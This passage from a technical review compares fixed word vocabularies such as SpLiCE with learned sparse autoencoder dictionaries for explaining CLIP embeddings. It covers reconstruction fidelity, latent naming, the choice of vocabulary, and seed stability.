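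| Variance unexplained | Cosine | BatchTopK | TopK | Matryoshka | ReLU | CEDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.87 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 27.3 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| 35% | 0.81 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

The last five columns give the average number of active latents or coordinates. The cosines are almost exactly √(1 − FVU), as expected for a good fit to centered embeddings, so the shared average isn't inflating them.

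A cosine of 0.87 from four latents is impressive, but the training data probably helped. These autoencoders were trained on ImageNet and tested on new ImageNet images, while Zaigrajew and colleagues trained theirs on web images. A dictionary of 6,144 atoms trained on 1,000 classes has room for several atoms per class. With fewer than two latents active per image, the dictionary may work largely as a list of typical ImageNet images.

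Embeddings rebuilt with the same error were not equally useful for classification. Kubaty and colleagues tested a linear classifier, trained on the original embeddings, on the rebuilt ones. At 25% unexplained variance, its cross-entropy was 1.95 for BatchTopK and 2.46 for ReLU, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% and 9% for the correct class. At 35%, that probability was only 2% to 4% across methods. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the codes still carried a good deal of information. However, the classifier lost confidence in the correct class even when the cosine similarity was above 0.8.

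All these figures are for the final embedding, one vector for a whole picture. Other researchers train autoencoders on patch tokens, the vectors that CLIP's image encoder computes for small squares of the picture. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with BatchTopK and an average of 30 active latents per token. CLIP ViT-B/16 divides a picture into 196 squares, so a full description would contain about 5,880 nonzero weights, compared with 30 in a 30-word SpLiCE code. A good reconstruction of one square, which may show only sky, also implies little about the final embedding. Peirone and colleagues point out that CLIP's patch vectors aren't aligned with text, so comparing them with class sentences wouldn't give a meaningful zero-shot score.

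### When a word list forces an error

Zhao and colleagues support their criticism of SpLiCE with a theorem. They place n image embeddings in the rows of a table A and assume that A = Z\*C\*ᵀ. The k columns of C\* are the true concept directions, and Z\* gives the amount of each concept in each image. A second table, C_W, holds the word directions. The theorem assumes that even the best combinations of words miss the true directions by at least δ:

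min over P of ‖C_W P − C\*‖ ≥ δ

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Then, whatever weights Z the method chooses,

‖A − Z C_Wᵀ‖ ≥ σ_k(Z\*) δ

The factor σ_k(Z\*) is the smallest singular value of Z\*. It is small if some concept hardly ever appears in the images, or if two concepts nearly always appear together in the same proportion. In either case, missing a direction loses little of the embedding.

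The proof splits each true direction into a weighted sum of word vectors and a remainder at right angles to every word vector. No choice of weights can reduce the error from the remainders. Together the remainders have a size of at least δ, so multiplying them by Z\* leaves an error of at least σ_k(Z\*)δ.

For example, suppose there is one true concept, (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the words cover only the first two coordinates. Then δ = 0.8. If 100 images each contain one unit of the concept, σ_k(Z\*) is √100 = 10, and the theorem gives a minimum error of 8. The actual error is also 8, because each image loses 0.8 and √(100 × 0.8²) = 8.

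However, the theorem is of little use for a large vocabulary. If the words span the whole space, each true direction is exactly some combination of them, so δ and the bound are both zero. SpLiCE's 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions would fail to span the space only if they all exactly satisfied the same linear equation, which is very unlikely.

The bound also covers weights that would make poor explanations, because the theorem allows Z to contain any number of positive and negative values. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1) span the plane, so they can reconstruct (0, 1) perfectly, but only as 10 times the second atom minus 9.95 times the first.

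In practice, SpLiCE is limited because its weights must be nonnegative and mostly zero. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, so unrestricted weights can fit the embedding (0.8, −0.6) exactly. With nonnegative weights, the best fit is 0.8 times (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the embedding. The missing part, (0, −0.6), would require a negative weight on (0, 1).

Adding the atom (0.6, −0.8) makes the fit exact again, with 0.35 times (1, 0) plus 0.75 times the new atom. The new atom enlarges the cone, the set of vectors that nonnegative weights can reach. The span is unchanged, and δ was already zero. If the code may contain only one atom, the new atom alone gives a cosine of 0.96. The remaining error comes entirely from the one-atom limit, because the nonnegativity rule no longer adds any.

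SpLiCE is probably closer to this last case. In tests by Bhalla and colleagues, allowing negative weights improved the cosine only marginally, so the centered words must already approximate most directions fairly well. Both cosine and accuracy were worse without centering. The recovery at 512 words also suggests that length is the tighter constraint.

A dictionary trained only on text can reconstruct image embeddings closely, which makes it harder to blame text directions themselves for what word vocabularies lose. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder only on the text embeddings of CC3M captions, then applied it to ImageNet images. It left 1.5% of the variance unexplained, with about 1,230 active latents. This doesn't show that a short list of words would do as well, because the autoencoder's atoms could point in any direction and it used more active latents than the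 embedding has dimensions.

Small learned dictionaries can also lose usable information, even though their directions are fitted to data. Varimax, the rotation that Zhao and colleagues use, discards everything outside its k directions. With 50 directions, average zero-shot accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.5% on Waterbirds (birds against land and water backgrounds), but fell from 81.2% to 78.1% on CelebA (celebrity faces) and from 6.2% to 3.8% on iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras).

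### Which comparisons are like for like

Most of these studies hold only some conditions constant. Methods in the same row of the table use the same CLIP model, but the model is not the same in every row.

| Comparison | Code length | Dictionary size | Data behind the atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla: words, random and learned atoms | compared over a range | equal, 15,000 | web captions, none, MSCOCO images |
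| Peirone: SpLiCE, EXPLAIN-R, GRACE | not matched | 15,000 or 18,490 | web captions, captions of ImageNet pictures |
| Zhao: Varimax and SpLiCE | same number of concepts, counted differently | k against 15,000 | ImageNet images, web captions |
| Zaigrajew: autoencoders | not matched | equal, 6,144 | equal, CC3M images |
| Kubaty: autoencoders and CEDAR | compared at equal error | 6,144 against 768 | equal, ImageNet images |

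Zhao and colleagues found that Varimax reconstructed ImageNet embeddings with much higher cosine similarity than SpLiCE at comparable numbers of concepts. With 50 concepts, Varimax uses the same 50 directions for every image and gives all of them a positive or negative weight in nearly every image, whereas SpLiCE chooses 50 words for each image from a vocabulary of 15,000. The larger vocabulary gives SpLiCE far more choice, while Varimax can use negative weights and fits its directions to image embeddings. Varimax's lead is therefore good evidence that it reconstructs embeddings more closely, but a list of 50 signed weights is not a short explanation.

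A larger dictionary makes a good match easier to find. Kubaty and colleagues account for this by scoring each method on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose its active atoms. A lower score means the method encodes less information. At 30% unexplained variance, CEDAR and the Matryoshka autoencoder both needed a little over five active atoms, but CEDAR chose them from 768 axes and scored 30, while the autoencoder chose from 6,144 latents and scored 41. BatchTopK scored lower than both, at 21. Ten words from SpLiCE's list would score about 81.

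None of the five comparisons tests SpLiCE against a sparse autoencoder, but the indirect evidence clearly favors autoencoders for staying close to the original embedding. Four to eight autoencoder latents can reach a cosine of 0.87. SpLiCE's words often do no better than random directions, and 20 of those would reach only about 0.55 by the earlier estimate. The models and images differ, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

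The evidence on predictions is less one-sided. In the one test that matched both dictionary size and code length, words gave better zero-shot accuracy than a dictionary learned from images. The learned dictionary wasn't a sparse autoencoder, and it was trained on pictures of everyday scenes rather than ImageNet's animals and objects. This is still the most relevant result for anyone who wants to explain zero-shot predictions with a dozen atoms. Learned dictionaries are the better choice when the goal is a close copy of the embedding itself.

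## How the choice of words limits what can be reported

A missing word affects the two approaches differently. A fixed-vocabulary decomposition uses the words as its atoms, so if the list lacks a concept, the solver has to build it from other words or leave it in the residual, which changes the code. A learned dictionary uses words only after training, to label the latents. If the right word is missing, the latent gets the wrong label but still activates on the same images with the same weight.

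For example, suppose that CLIP's direction for the merganser, a kind of diving duck, is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), that "duck" is (1, 0, 0) and that "red" is (0, 1, 0). An image embedding points exactly along the merganser direction. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the results are:

| Method | "merganser" in the list | "merganser" missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | 1 "merganser" | 0.6 "duck" plus 0.48 "red", with a residual of length 0.64 |
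| Learned dictionary | latent 12 at weight 1, named "merganser" | latent 12 at weight 1, named "duck" |

In the fixed code, 59% of the embedding's squared length moves to other words and 41% ends up in the residual. Averaging such codes over a dataset will overstate how often ducks and red appear. The learned code is the same in both columns, and a better word list can correct the label later without changing the code. Adding a word to SpLiCE's list requires solving for every image's code again, and the weights of other words may change, as the "dog on grass" example showed.

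This difference holds only if names are not used to compute the code. Gong, Zhang and Dou replaced their learned atoms with the embeddings of captions, and De Santis and colleagues trained a new layer to predict named concepts. In both systems, a bad name changes the scores as well as the labels.

### Species and breeds

SpLiCE's accuracy on ImageNet improved when Bhalla and colleagues added class names such as "American Staffordshire terrier" to its word list, but part of that gain comes from adding the classifier's own labels. The embedding of a class name is probably very close to that of the sentence "A photo of a" followed by the same name, so a single weight in the code can be enough to preserve the classifier's prediction. The explanation for a merganser prediction is then "red-breasted merganser", which the user already knew from the prediction. It doesn't show whether the bird's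 crest or the water around it mattered. The test does show that missing words reduce accuracy, but adding class names to the list is a poor way to explain predictions.

Without the class name, SpLiCE described ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers mainly as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues consider this a perfect description of black retrievers with poodle-like fur, and it is a good one for a reader who knows the class. But someone who saw only the three phrases might picture a poodle beside a black retriever, because the code can't show that the phrases apply to the same animal. A search for images with a high weight on "poodle" would also return these retrievers. The words for Dalmatians, which concern dogs and black and white spots, are easier to combine into one animal because none names a different breed.

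When the right word is in the list, SpLiCE can track the concept quite well. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012 and compared the weights on "convertible" and "yellow" with the shares of convertibles and yellow cars in each year. The weights generally followed the true trends, including a rise in brightly colored sports cars in the early 2000s. Because the weights have no meaningful unit, they show when yellow cars became more common but not what percentage of cars were yellow.

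### Lists of different sizes and from different sources

Bhalla and colleagues also tried replacing their caption words with concepts written by a language model, from earlier work on bottleneck models. On CIFAR-100, both zero-shot accuracy and cosine similarity worsened significantly. They take this as support for using a large, general list. But lists written for particular classes are probably also much shorter than 15,000 entries, so the worse results may be due to the list's size as much as its source.

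Another of their tests separates the two better. They built a second list from MSCOCO captions in the same way and compared the 10,000 and the 5,000 most common words from each source. The two 10,000-word lists performed almost identically on CIFAR-100. Halving them left the cosine similarity unchanged but lowered accuracy, likely because CIFAR-100 has classes with fairly rare names, such as "porcupine" and "shrew". Losing one such word hardly affects the average cosine, but it can change the predictions for a whole class.

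Peirone and colleagues tested GRACE with a wider range of vocabularies, all on video. The table gives the correlation between GRACE's codes and people's ratings of how similar two videos are, then the accuracy at picking which of five clips matches a description.

| Vocabulary | Words | Correlation with ratings | Clips from one video | Clips from different videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent verbs and nouns from captions | 2,139 | 0.56 | 36.1% | 82.1% |
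| The same list, pruned | 343 | 0.51 | not reported | not reported |
| The same list, pruned further | 79 | 0.42 | not reported | not reported |
| Grouped verbs and nouns | 700 | 0.51 | 35.4% | 81.4% |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 0.52 | 34.8% | 80.3% |

To prune the list, they calculated how many perpendicular directions account for 90% or 50% of the squared size of the table of word embeddings. They then chose that many words one at a time, always taking the word whose embedding had the largest part not covered by earlier choices. The 90% threshold left 343 words, 16% of the full list, which kept about nine tenths of the correlation. The 50% threshold left 79 words, which kept three quarters. The theorem by Zhao and colleagues becomes relevant again at that size, because 79 words span at most 79 dimensions and no choice of weights can represent anything outside those dimensions.

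Peirone and colleagues made the GPT-5.4 list with very little work, by asking the model for every concept that might appear in videos of human activity. Its 414 entries did slightly better on the similarity ratings than the 700 grouped ones. The grouped list merges "brush", "clean", "dust", "mop", "sanitize" and "scrub" into "clean", so a video of someone mopping and one of someone dusting get the same word. A lead of about 0.01 on 610 pairs of videos is too small to show that the GPT-5.4 list is better, but it suggests that fine distinctions matter at least as much as length.

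Peirone and colleagues conclude that GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary. This is fair for everyday content, but they used the same word list in training and testing, so GRACE's gate and rotation could adapt to the available words. SpLiCE has no such training, so it cannot adapt in this way.

Their own image results include an exception, the flower species in Flowers102. When they replaced words from captions of ImageNet pictures with words from LAION captions, agreement with CLIP's predictions on Flowers102 fell from 41.8% to 31.9%. It hardly changed on ImageNet (from 60.2% to 59.9%) and fell a little on dishes of food (from 66.8% to 64.8%). A general word list seems good enough for everyday subjects such as kitchens and cars, but not for specialized ones, where one plausible list can give much worse results than another. It is probably worth trying at least two lists when decomposing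 pictures of plants or skin lesions.

### Synonyms and what people write in captions

A long word list may cover fewer things than its length suggests. SpLiCE's pruning removes a word only if its cosine similarity with another exceeds 0.9, and many near-synonyms fall below that. Peirone and colleagues found 120 groups of related words in the LAION list, with a median size of about 110 entries. One group of 101 entries included "staring", "gazing", "focused", "observing" and "admiring". Another included "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry".

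A count of the images with a positive weight on "staring" will miss those where the solver put the weight on "gazing" instead. Adding up the weights within each group would give steadier counts, but it would treat "admiring" and "focused" as the same thing. Merging the words before fitting is riskier because it removes distinctions from the dictionary itself.

The source of the captions also affects which concepts have a word. Web captions contain many brand names and phrases from shops. In GRACE's codes, "casio g", apparently a fragment of the watch name Casio G-Shock, was among the strongest concepts for digital watches, but also for cassette players, digital clocks and oscilloscopes. "Flower delivery" and "fast delivery" ranked high for rickshaws. These phrases may reflect real associations in CLIP, which also learned from web captions, but they make odd explanations. A reader could easily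 take "casio g" to mean that the picture shows a watch.

Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the LAION captions have biases and that frequent words may not cover every important concept CLIP encodes. They also found that verbs, like adjectives, were much rarer than nouns in SpLiCE's codes and had smaller weights, which they attribute partly to CLIP's focus on objects. SpLiCE is therefore better at showing which objects are in a picture than what they are doing.

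Users can add any word to the vocabulary without retraining, which is an advantage over methods that require it. But they first have to suspect that a word is missing. If the vocabulary lacks "merganser", an image of one might be coded as "duck" and "red", and nothing in that code would show that "merganser" was missing.

### A close match or a coherent list

Even with a very large vocabulary, there is a trade-off between how well the chosen words fit a vector and how much sense they make together. Gentile and colleagues measured this trade-off with SITH, their method for describing the weights of CLIP's image encoder without using any images. For each attention head, SITH takes the matrix that determines what information the head passes on and uses singular value decomposition to split it into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from its input and one that it writes to its output.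 SITH then projects the output direction into CLIP's shared space and describes it as a positively weighted sum of a few entries from ConceptNet 5.5, a public database of everyday concepts.

SITH chooses the entries one at a time. Each candidate c gets the score

r·c + λ × (average of c·s over the entries s already chosen)

where r is the residual. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second is the bonus for resembling earlier choices. For example, suppose a direction is mostly "red" and partly "apple", and SITH has already chosen "red". The candidate "apple" has a dot product of 0.35 with the residual and 0.10 with "red", while "scarlet" has 0.10 and 0.80. With λ = 0.3, "apple" scores 0.38 and "scarlet" 0.34, so the description includes both parts. With λ = 0.4 the scores are 0.39 and 0.42, and the second word is "scarlet". Both settings are within the range that Gentile and colleagues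 tested.

The SITH paper compared SITH's rule for choosing words with two simpler rules, using between 5 and 50 words per direction. It measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between the original direction and the one rebuilt from the chosen words. To measure coherence, it had GPT-5-mini rate each set of words from 1 (e.g. "vintage toaster" with "hiking") to 5 (e.g. "cat" with "feline fur").

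- Taking the words with the highest cosine gave very coherent sets but poor reconstructions, which hardly improved with more words.
- Choosing words only for fit, with λ = 0, gave close reconstructions but disjointed sets, even with only five words.
- SITH's rule came between the two, with reconstructions fairly close to the originals and words that mostly belonged together.

The coherence rating doesn't measure whether a description is complete. Five words for shades of red would get a high rating even for a direction that was half "apple", so the two scores are useful only together. Cosine matching has the same weakness when used to name learned latents, because the words closest to a latent are often near-synonyms.

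A group of imperfect phrases can convey a concept that the list doesn't name well. For one direction, SITH returned "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Each phrase is misleading by itself, but they all clearly describe pairs. A reader who saw only the top entry, "two girls", could miss that concept.

No rule rebuilt every direction perfectly, even with 50 words. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the missing part is non-semantic, and they found that replacing the last layer's directions with the rebuilt ones barely lowered zero-shot accuracy. This test has the same weakness as SpLiCE's zero-shot results, because the same text encoder embeds both the class names and the concepts.

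A better vocabulary can't make up for describing too large a unit, such as a whole attention head. Gentile and colleagues also used ConceptNet as the vocabulary for TextSpan, the earlier method that describes each head with one set of sentences. They used a vision-language model to score how well each description matched the images it was supposed to cover, and TextSpan's descriptions were still coarser than SITH's descriptions of single directions.

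### Renaming latents

With a learned dictionary, a researcher can change the word list to get new labels without changing the codes. Rao and colleagues did this with pairs of latents that shared a name under their list of 20,000 single words.

| Original name | After adding more specific phrases | After removing the original name |
|---|---|---|
| "bridges" | "arch bridge" | "prague" |
| "bridges" | "suspension bridge" | "lisbon" |
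| "tree" | "christmas tree" | "ornaments" |
| "tree" | "tree in field" | "branches" |

The autoencoder separated arch bridges from suspension bridges, although the word list had no word for either. This is perhaps the best evidence that learning directions before naming them can reveal distinctions that a preset list would blur. SpLiCE, with "bridges" as its only relevant entry, would give both kinds that word and could express the difference only through other words.

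The labels in the last column make some sense, since Prague has a well-known arch bridge and Lisbon a suspension bridge. But someone who saw "lisbon" given as the explanation for a picture of San Francisco would conclude that CLIP had mistaken one city for the other, when the latent had correctly detected a suspension bridge. Rao and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations and don't report how often adding phrases improved a name.

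They did run a user study on names in general. They sorted all 8,192 latents by the cosine between the atom and its assigned word, then drew five at random from each of three bands: the top 2,000, the middle 4,192 and the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they drew nine neurons (individual coordinates of CLIP's own embedding) from the same three bands. CLIP-Dissect, an existing naming tool, named these from the same word list. For each latent or neuron, 22 participants saw 12 strongly activating images, four from each of three datasets, and rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared one recognizable concept and, if so, whether the word described it.

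The latents were significantly more consistent than the neurons. In both groups, consistency fell as the cosine fell, and some latents in the bottom band showed no concept that people could recognize. Consistent latents usually had accurate names, but participants rated some of these names poorly. Rao and colleagues think the limited vocabulary may be the reason.

Five latents per band is a very small sample, and the participants came from the researchers' own institution. The latents and neurons were also named by different methods, so comparing their names also compares the methods. The consistency ratings are more trustworthy because they don't depend on the words. If the sample is at all representative, the bottom band matters a good deal, since it contains about a quarter of the dictionary. A larger vocabulary can replace a poor name such as "lisbon" with "suspension bridge", but it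 can't name a latent whose images have nothing in common.

A second test used SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs labeled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues named the latents using only these attributes and discarded latents that matched none of them well. When several latents had the same name, they used the strongest activation. They set a threshold for each attribute on held-out images, then compared the predicted attributes with the true ones using the Jaccard index, the number of attributes in both lists divided by the number in either.

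The autoencoder's latents scored 18.3%, while comparing the image embedding directly with the text embedding of each attribute scored 22.0%. If the true and predicted lists each had ten attributes, about 3.1 would match at the first score and 3.6 at the second. An earlier bottleneck method, CDM, scored 15.7% in a similar test. The autoencoder wasn't trained on this dataset, so a modest score is understandable. But for users who already know which attributes they want to detect, plain CLIP did better, and the learned dictionary only added a step where information could be lost.

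### How many latents have a usable name

Zaigrajew and colleagues found that only 140 of the 6,144 latents in their main Matryoshka model passed the naming checks. There were 1,136 matches between latents and words with a cosine above 0.42. Keeping only the best word for each latent left 237, and requiring that word to score at least twice as high as the runner-up left 140.

Synonyms in the word list can therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall in this model. Dropping the rule about the runner-up would raise the share of named latents from 2.3% to 3.9%. For the TopK autoencoder with 64 active latents, the same change would raise the count from 238 (3.9%) to 873 (14.2%). The number of named latents depends heavily on both the model and the rule, so 140 is not a count of all the concepts in the dictionary.

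Larger dictionaries didn't help. The Matryoshka model had 140 valid names with 6,144 latents but only 121 with 24,576. The extra latents may have split broad concepts into narrower ones that had no good match in a list of mostly common single words. Many of the extra latents may also not represent any particular concept. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some unnamed latents probably represent concepts that take several words to describe, like the two kinds of bridge. Others may be hard to match because they are more general or more specific than the available words. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that "mammal" may match both a "cat" latent and a "dog" latent, and that a latent whose top words are all dog breeds may just mean "dog".

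Named latents are more common among this model's strongest activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues found 21 activations above 15 in ImageNet's validation images, and 8 of them (38%) involved a latent with a valid name. That is far above 2.3%, but the sample is tiny, and for the TopK model with 64 active latents the figure was 0 out of 18. They suspect that very strong activations in tightly constrained models represent more complex features.

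About 1,050 latents are active for an average image. If named latents were active as often as the others, about 24 of these would have a valid name, which is close to the length of a typical SpLiCE explanation. The remaining latents, more than 1,000, would have no valid name.

### What an unnamed latent is good for

Missing or poor labels for a sparse autoencoder's latents don't affect the code or any prediction made from it, and better labels can be added later. Until then, someone who wants to know why a classifier chose "glacier" learns nothing from an explanation that lists latent 3,107 without a name, and one that lists "lisbon" may mislead them.

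Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds with only five latents per class. The landbird latents were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". When sorting these into bird and non-bird concepts, they grouped "clic" with "forest", though the word itself is no evidence for or against that choice.

With a learned dictionary, a user can still check a latent's name by looking at the images that activate it most. If those images showed suspension bridges, the user would quickly see that "lisbon" was a bad label. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked their "smile" latent using both images and captions. The top captions included several about smiling people and one about a football player who was "all smiles" over a contract, which supported the name. This is an advantage over a fixed vocabulary, where a missing concept has no unit of its own whose top images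 a user could inspect.

Inspection works for latents that are consistent but badly named. It doesn't help with those in which people in the user study saw no common concept. At one minute each, inspecting the 6,004 latents without a valid name in the Matryoshka model would take about 100 hours.

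## Whether learned directions are stable and match concepts people define

The strongest objection to learned dictionaries is that different training runs may find different latents. Many dictionaries fit the same embeddings equally well, so a latent may come from one training run rather than from CLIP. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable because even unlimited data wouldn't single out one answer. Checking a latent's name takes work, and the result is useful for another dictionary only if that dictionary contains the same latent.

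### How two dictionaries can fit equally well

For example, suppose part of an embedding records color as a point on a circle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240 and magenta at 300. One training run might learn atoms for red, green and blue, and another might learn yellow, cyan and magenta. Either set can reconstruct every color exactly from at most two atoms with positive weights, and if all colors are equally common, the average sparsity penalty is the same. But a yellow picture is "red" plus "green" in the first dictionary and "yellow" alone in the second, and no atom in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any atom in the other.

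The ambiguity shrinks if some colors are much more common than others. If nearly all pictures were pure red, green or blue, the first dictionary would usually need one atom where the second needs two, so training would favor the first. Some atoms should therefore be stable and others not.

A fixed vocabulary avoids this problem because the text encoder gives "sofa" the same embedding every time. SpLiCE's solver doesn't depend on a random start, so anyone who uses the same word list and settings should get the same code for a picture. But the code can change abruptly between similar pictures. Suppose the atoms for "sofa" and "couch" have a cosine of 0.9 and λ is 0.25. An embedding midway between them gets a weight of 0.38 on each word. Turning it 10 degrees toward either word raises that word's weight to 0.75 and drops the other's to zero. The two turned embeddings have a cosine of 0.94 with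 each other, so a slightly different crop of the same photograph might be enough to swap the words.

This matters less than a change in the learned dictionary, because readers know that "sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing but can't as easily tell that two unnamed latents from different runs divide up the same colors.

### What changes when the seed changes

Researchers test stability by repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that determines choices such as the starting weights. Much of the evidence comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on part of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition"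 and not a list of the features the model uses.

Image models show a similar problem. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a stability of about 0.5 for TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions. To measure stability, a program pairs each atom in one dictionary with a different atom in the other so that the average cosine is as high as possible:

stability = max over pairings π of (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ·d′_π(i)

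The two color dictionaries would score exactly 0.5 even though they have no atom in common. A score of 0.5 can also mean, roughly, that half the concepts stay the same and the rest are new, which is how *Archetypal SAE* interprets it.

*Archetypal SAE* addresses instability by restricting each atom to weighted averages of representative data points, which seemed to make dictionaries much more stable. However, in *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out that all the archetypal runs started from the same dictionary, so they agreed before training began. On DINOv2 embeddings of rabbit pictures, the average cosine distance between two runs was 0.43 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts and 0.24 for archetypal ones. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the ordinary autoencoders a shared starting dictionary, the distance fell to 0.07. In a language model, archetypal dictionaries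 with different starts converged more slowly than ordinary ones. The tests are small, but Brzozowski and Chung argue convincingly that agreement between runs reveals little about the data if the runs started from the same dictionary.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of runs, but few atoms were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

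The unstable atoms were active less often than the stable ones. Deleting them also damaged the reconstruction much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency. As a group, though, the unstable atoms covered much the same region of the space in every run, as one would expect from the color example, where the circle stays the same but the atoms divide it differently each time. This suggests that an unstable atom can be part of something real. It doesn't identify any particular concept, because the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space.

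### Common concepts are stable and rare ones are not

The most relevant evidence for CLIP comes from Papadimitriou and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute, who studied CLIP and three other vision-language models (SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2). They embedded the pictures and captions of COCO, which gave 600,000 embeddings per model. They then compared four kinds of sparse autoencoder with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, an older method that requires nonnegative weights. At the same sparsity, all the autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings more closely than the older method. The BatchTopK autoencoder did slightly better than the other three, so they used it for the rest of the study.

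They tested stability across seeds only on SigLIP 2, with five autoencoders of 4,096 latents each. The average stability was 0.16. They ranked the latents by energy, which they define as average activation over the dataset. The top 512 had about 99% of the total energy and a stability of 0.92. If these 512 are matched to the same counterparts when all 4,096 latents are compared, the directions of the other 3,584 have an average cosine of about 0.05 with their closest counterparts.

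Changing the training data gave a similar result. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on seven mixtures of images and captions, from five images per caption to five captions per image. The mixture changed how many image and text concepts the autoencoder found, but the most energetic concepts stayed much the same. The evidence for this is two-dimensional maps of the atoms, which are less precise than the stability scores.

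The 0.92 may be somewhat too high. Brzozowski and Chung warn that a shared average direction can inflate cosines between atoms, as it does between embeddings. In their DINOv2 test, the average cosine between cluster centers was 0.30 before they subtracted the mean and about zero afterward. The autoencoder that Papadimitriou and colleagues describe doesn't subtract the mean, so some of its high-energy atoms may match partly because they share that direction. This probably can't explain a score as high as 0.92, but it makes the score harder to compare with others.

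For someone choosing between words and learned atoms, the more serious problem is that the unstable concepts tend to be low-energy ones, such as "yaks" and "valentines day hearts". The high-energy examples include "red" and "two women", which a list of common words can largely express. Papadimitriou and colleagues stress that the low-energy concepts may be meaningful, and that the autoencoder misses them in some runs because they contribute so little to the reconstruction. Rare concepts are also the most likely to be missing from a word list, so a learned dictionary is least reliable for the concepts where it would be most useful.

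Training several autoencoders and keeping the atoms that recur would help with common concepts, but would tend to discard rare ones such as yaks. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary this way from pooled atoms, and after brief further training it reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

### Latents that respond only to pictures or only to text

Papadimitriou and colleagues also measured whether each latent responds to images, text or both. They define the modality score of latent i as

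E_image[zᵢ] / (E_image[zᵢ] + E_text[zᵢ])

where E is the average activation. A score of 1 means that only images activate the latent, and 0 means that only text does. In all four models, most latents had scores near one of these extremes, and almost all the energy was in such latents. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, call this a split dictionary. In a fully split dictionary, a picture of a dog and the caption "a dog" have no active latents in common.

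This could reflect the modality gap, with each atom pointing toward either the images or the captions. To check, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each atom as a classifier to distinguish image embeddings from text embeddings. Many high-energy atoms did this very well. But a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, so their directions contain almost no information about modality.

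An atom whose direction barely separates images from captions can still respond to only one of them, because the encoder keeps only the largest activations. For example, an atom's dot products might range from 0.05 to 0.20 for images and from 0.10 to 0.25 for captions. These ranges overlap heavily, but if the encoder keeps only values above 0.20, the latent will respond only to captions.

Image latents and text latents can still correspond to each other. The bridge score measures this for image latent i and text latent j:

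Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) zⱼ(caption)] × (dᵢ·dⱼ)

The bridge score between an image latent and a text latent is the product of two factors. The first is an average over matching pairs of pictures and captions, and is high if the two latents are often active for the same pair. The second is high if their atoms point in similar directions. A "surfboards" image latent and a "sea" text latent may often be active together, but their bridge score will be low if their atoms are nearly at right angles. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that links were often many-to-many. For example, the image concept "surfboards" was linked to a group of related descriptions instead of one text concept.

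These results make it riskier to name an image atom after the closest text embedding, but they don't rule it out. Rao and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on images, so its latents could not become text-only, but naming depends on the atom's direction. Suppose an image atom is (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the first coordinate represents "dog" and the second is specific to images. The word "dog" might be (0.6, 0, 0.8), with the third coordinate specific to text. Their cosine is only 0.36, although they represent the same concept. "Dog" will still rank first if all words have the same text-specific part, but a wrong word can rank first if those parts differ. The bridge score can help check the name, because it also requires the image latent to be active when a suitable caption is present.

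Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair from CLIP embeddings, then listed the atoms that contributed most. When the atoms came from an ordinary autoencoder, their names included "cactus" and "polar bear". An autoencoder trained to use the same latents for pictures and captions gave mostly apt names, such as "blond girl" and "blonde woman". This is a single case, but both dictionaries used the same naming rule, so the difference comes from the atoms.

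### Training that favors shared concepts

Kaushik and colleagues encourage shared latents by adding a penalty, Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²), where z is the code of an image and w is the code of its caption. The penalty is 1.41 if both codes use the same single latent at weight 1, and 2 if they use different ones. They also mask the same random set of latents in both codes during training. Comparing image codes directly with class-name codes gave 55.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with this training, up from 41.8% with a TopK autoencoder. CLIP's own embeddings reach 68.7%.

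They also prove that any split dictionary can be turned into one in which matching codes overlap, with one more active atom per embedding. Split dictionaries therefore aren't inevitable, but the proof allows one extra atom for every image-caption pair, so the new atoms might each describe only one pair.

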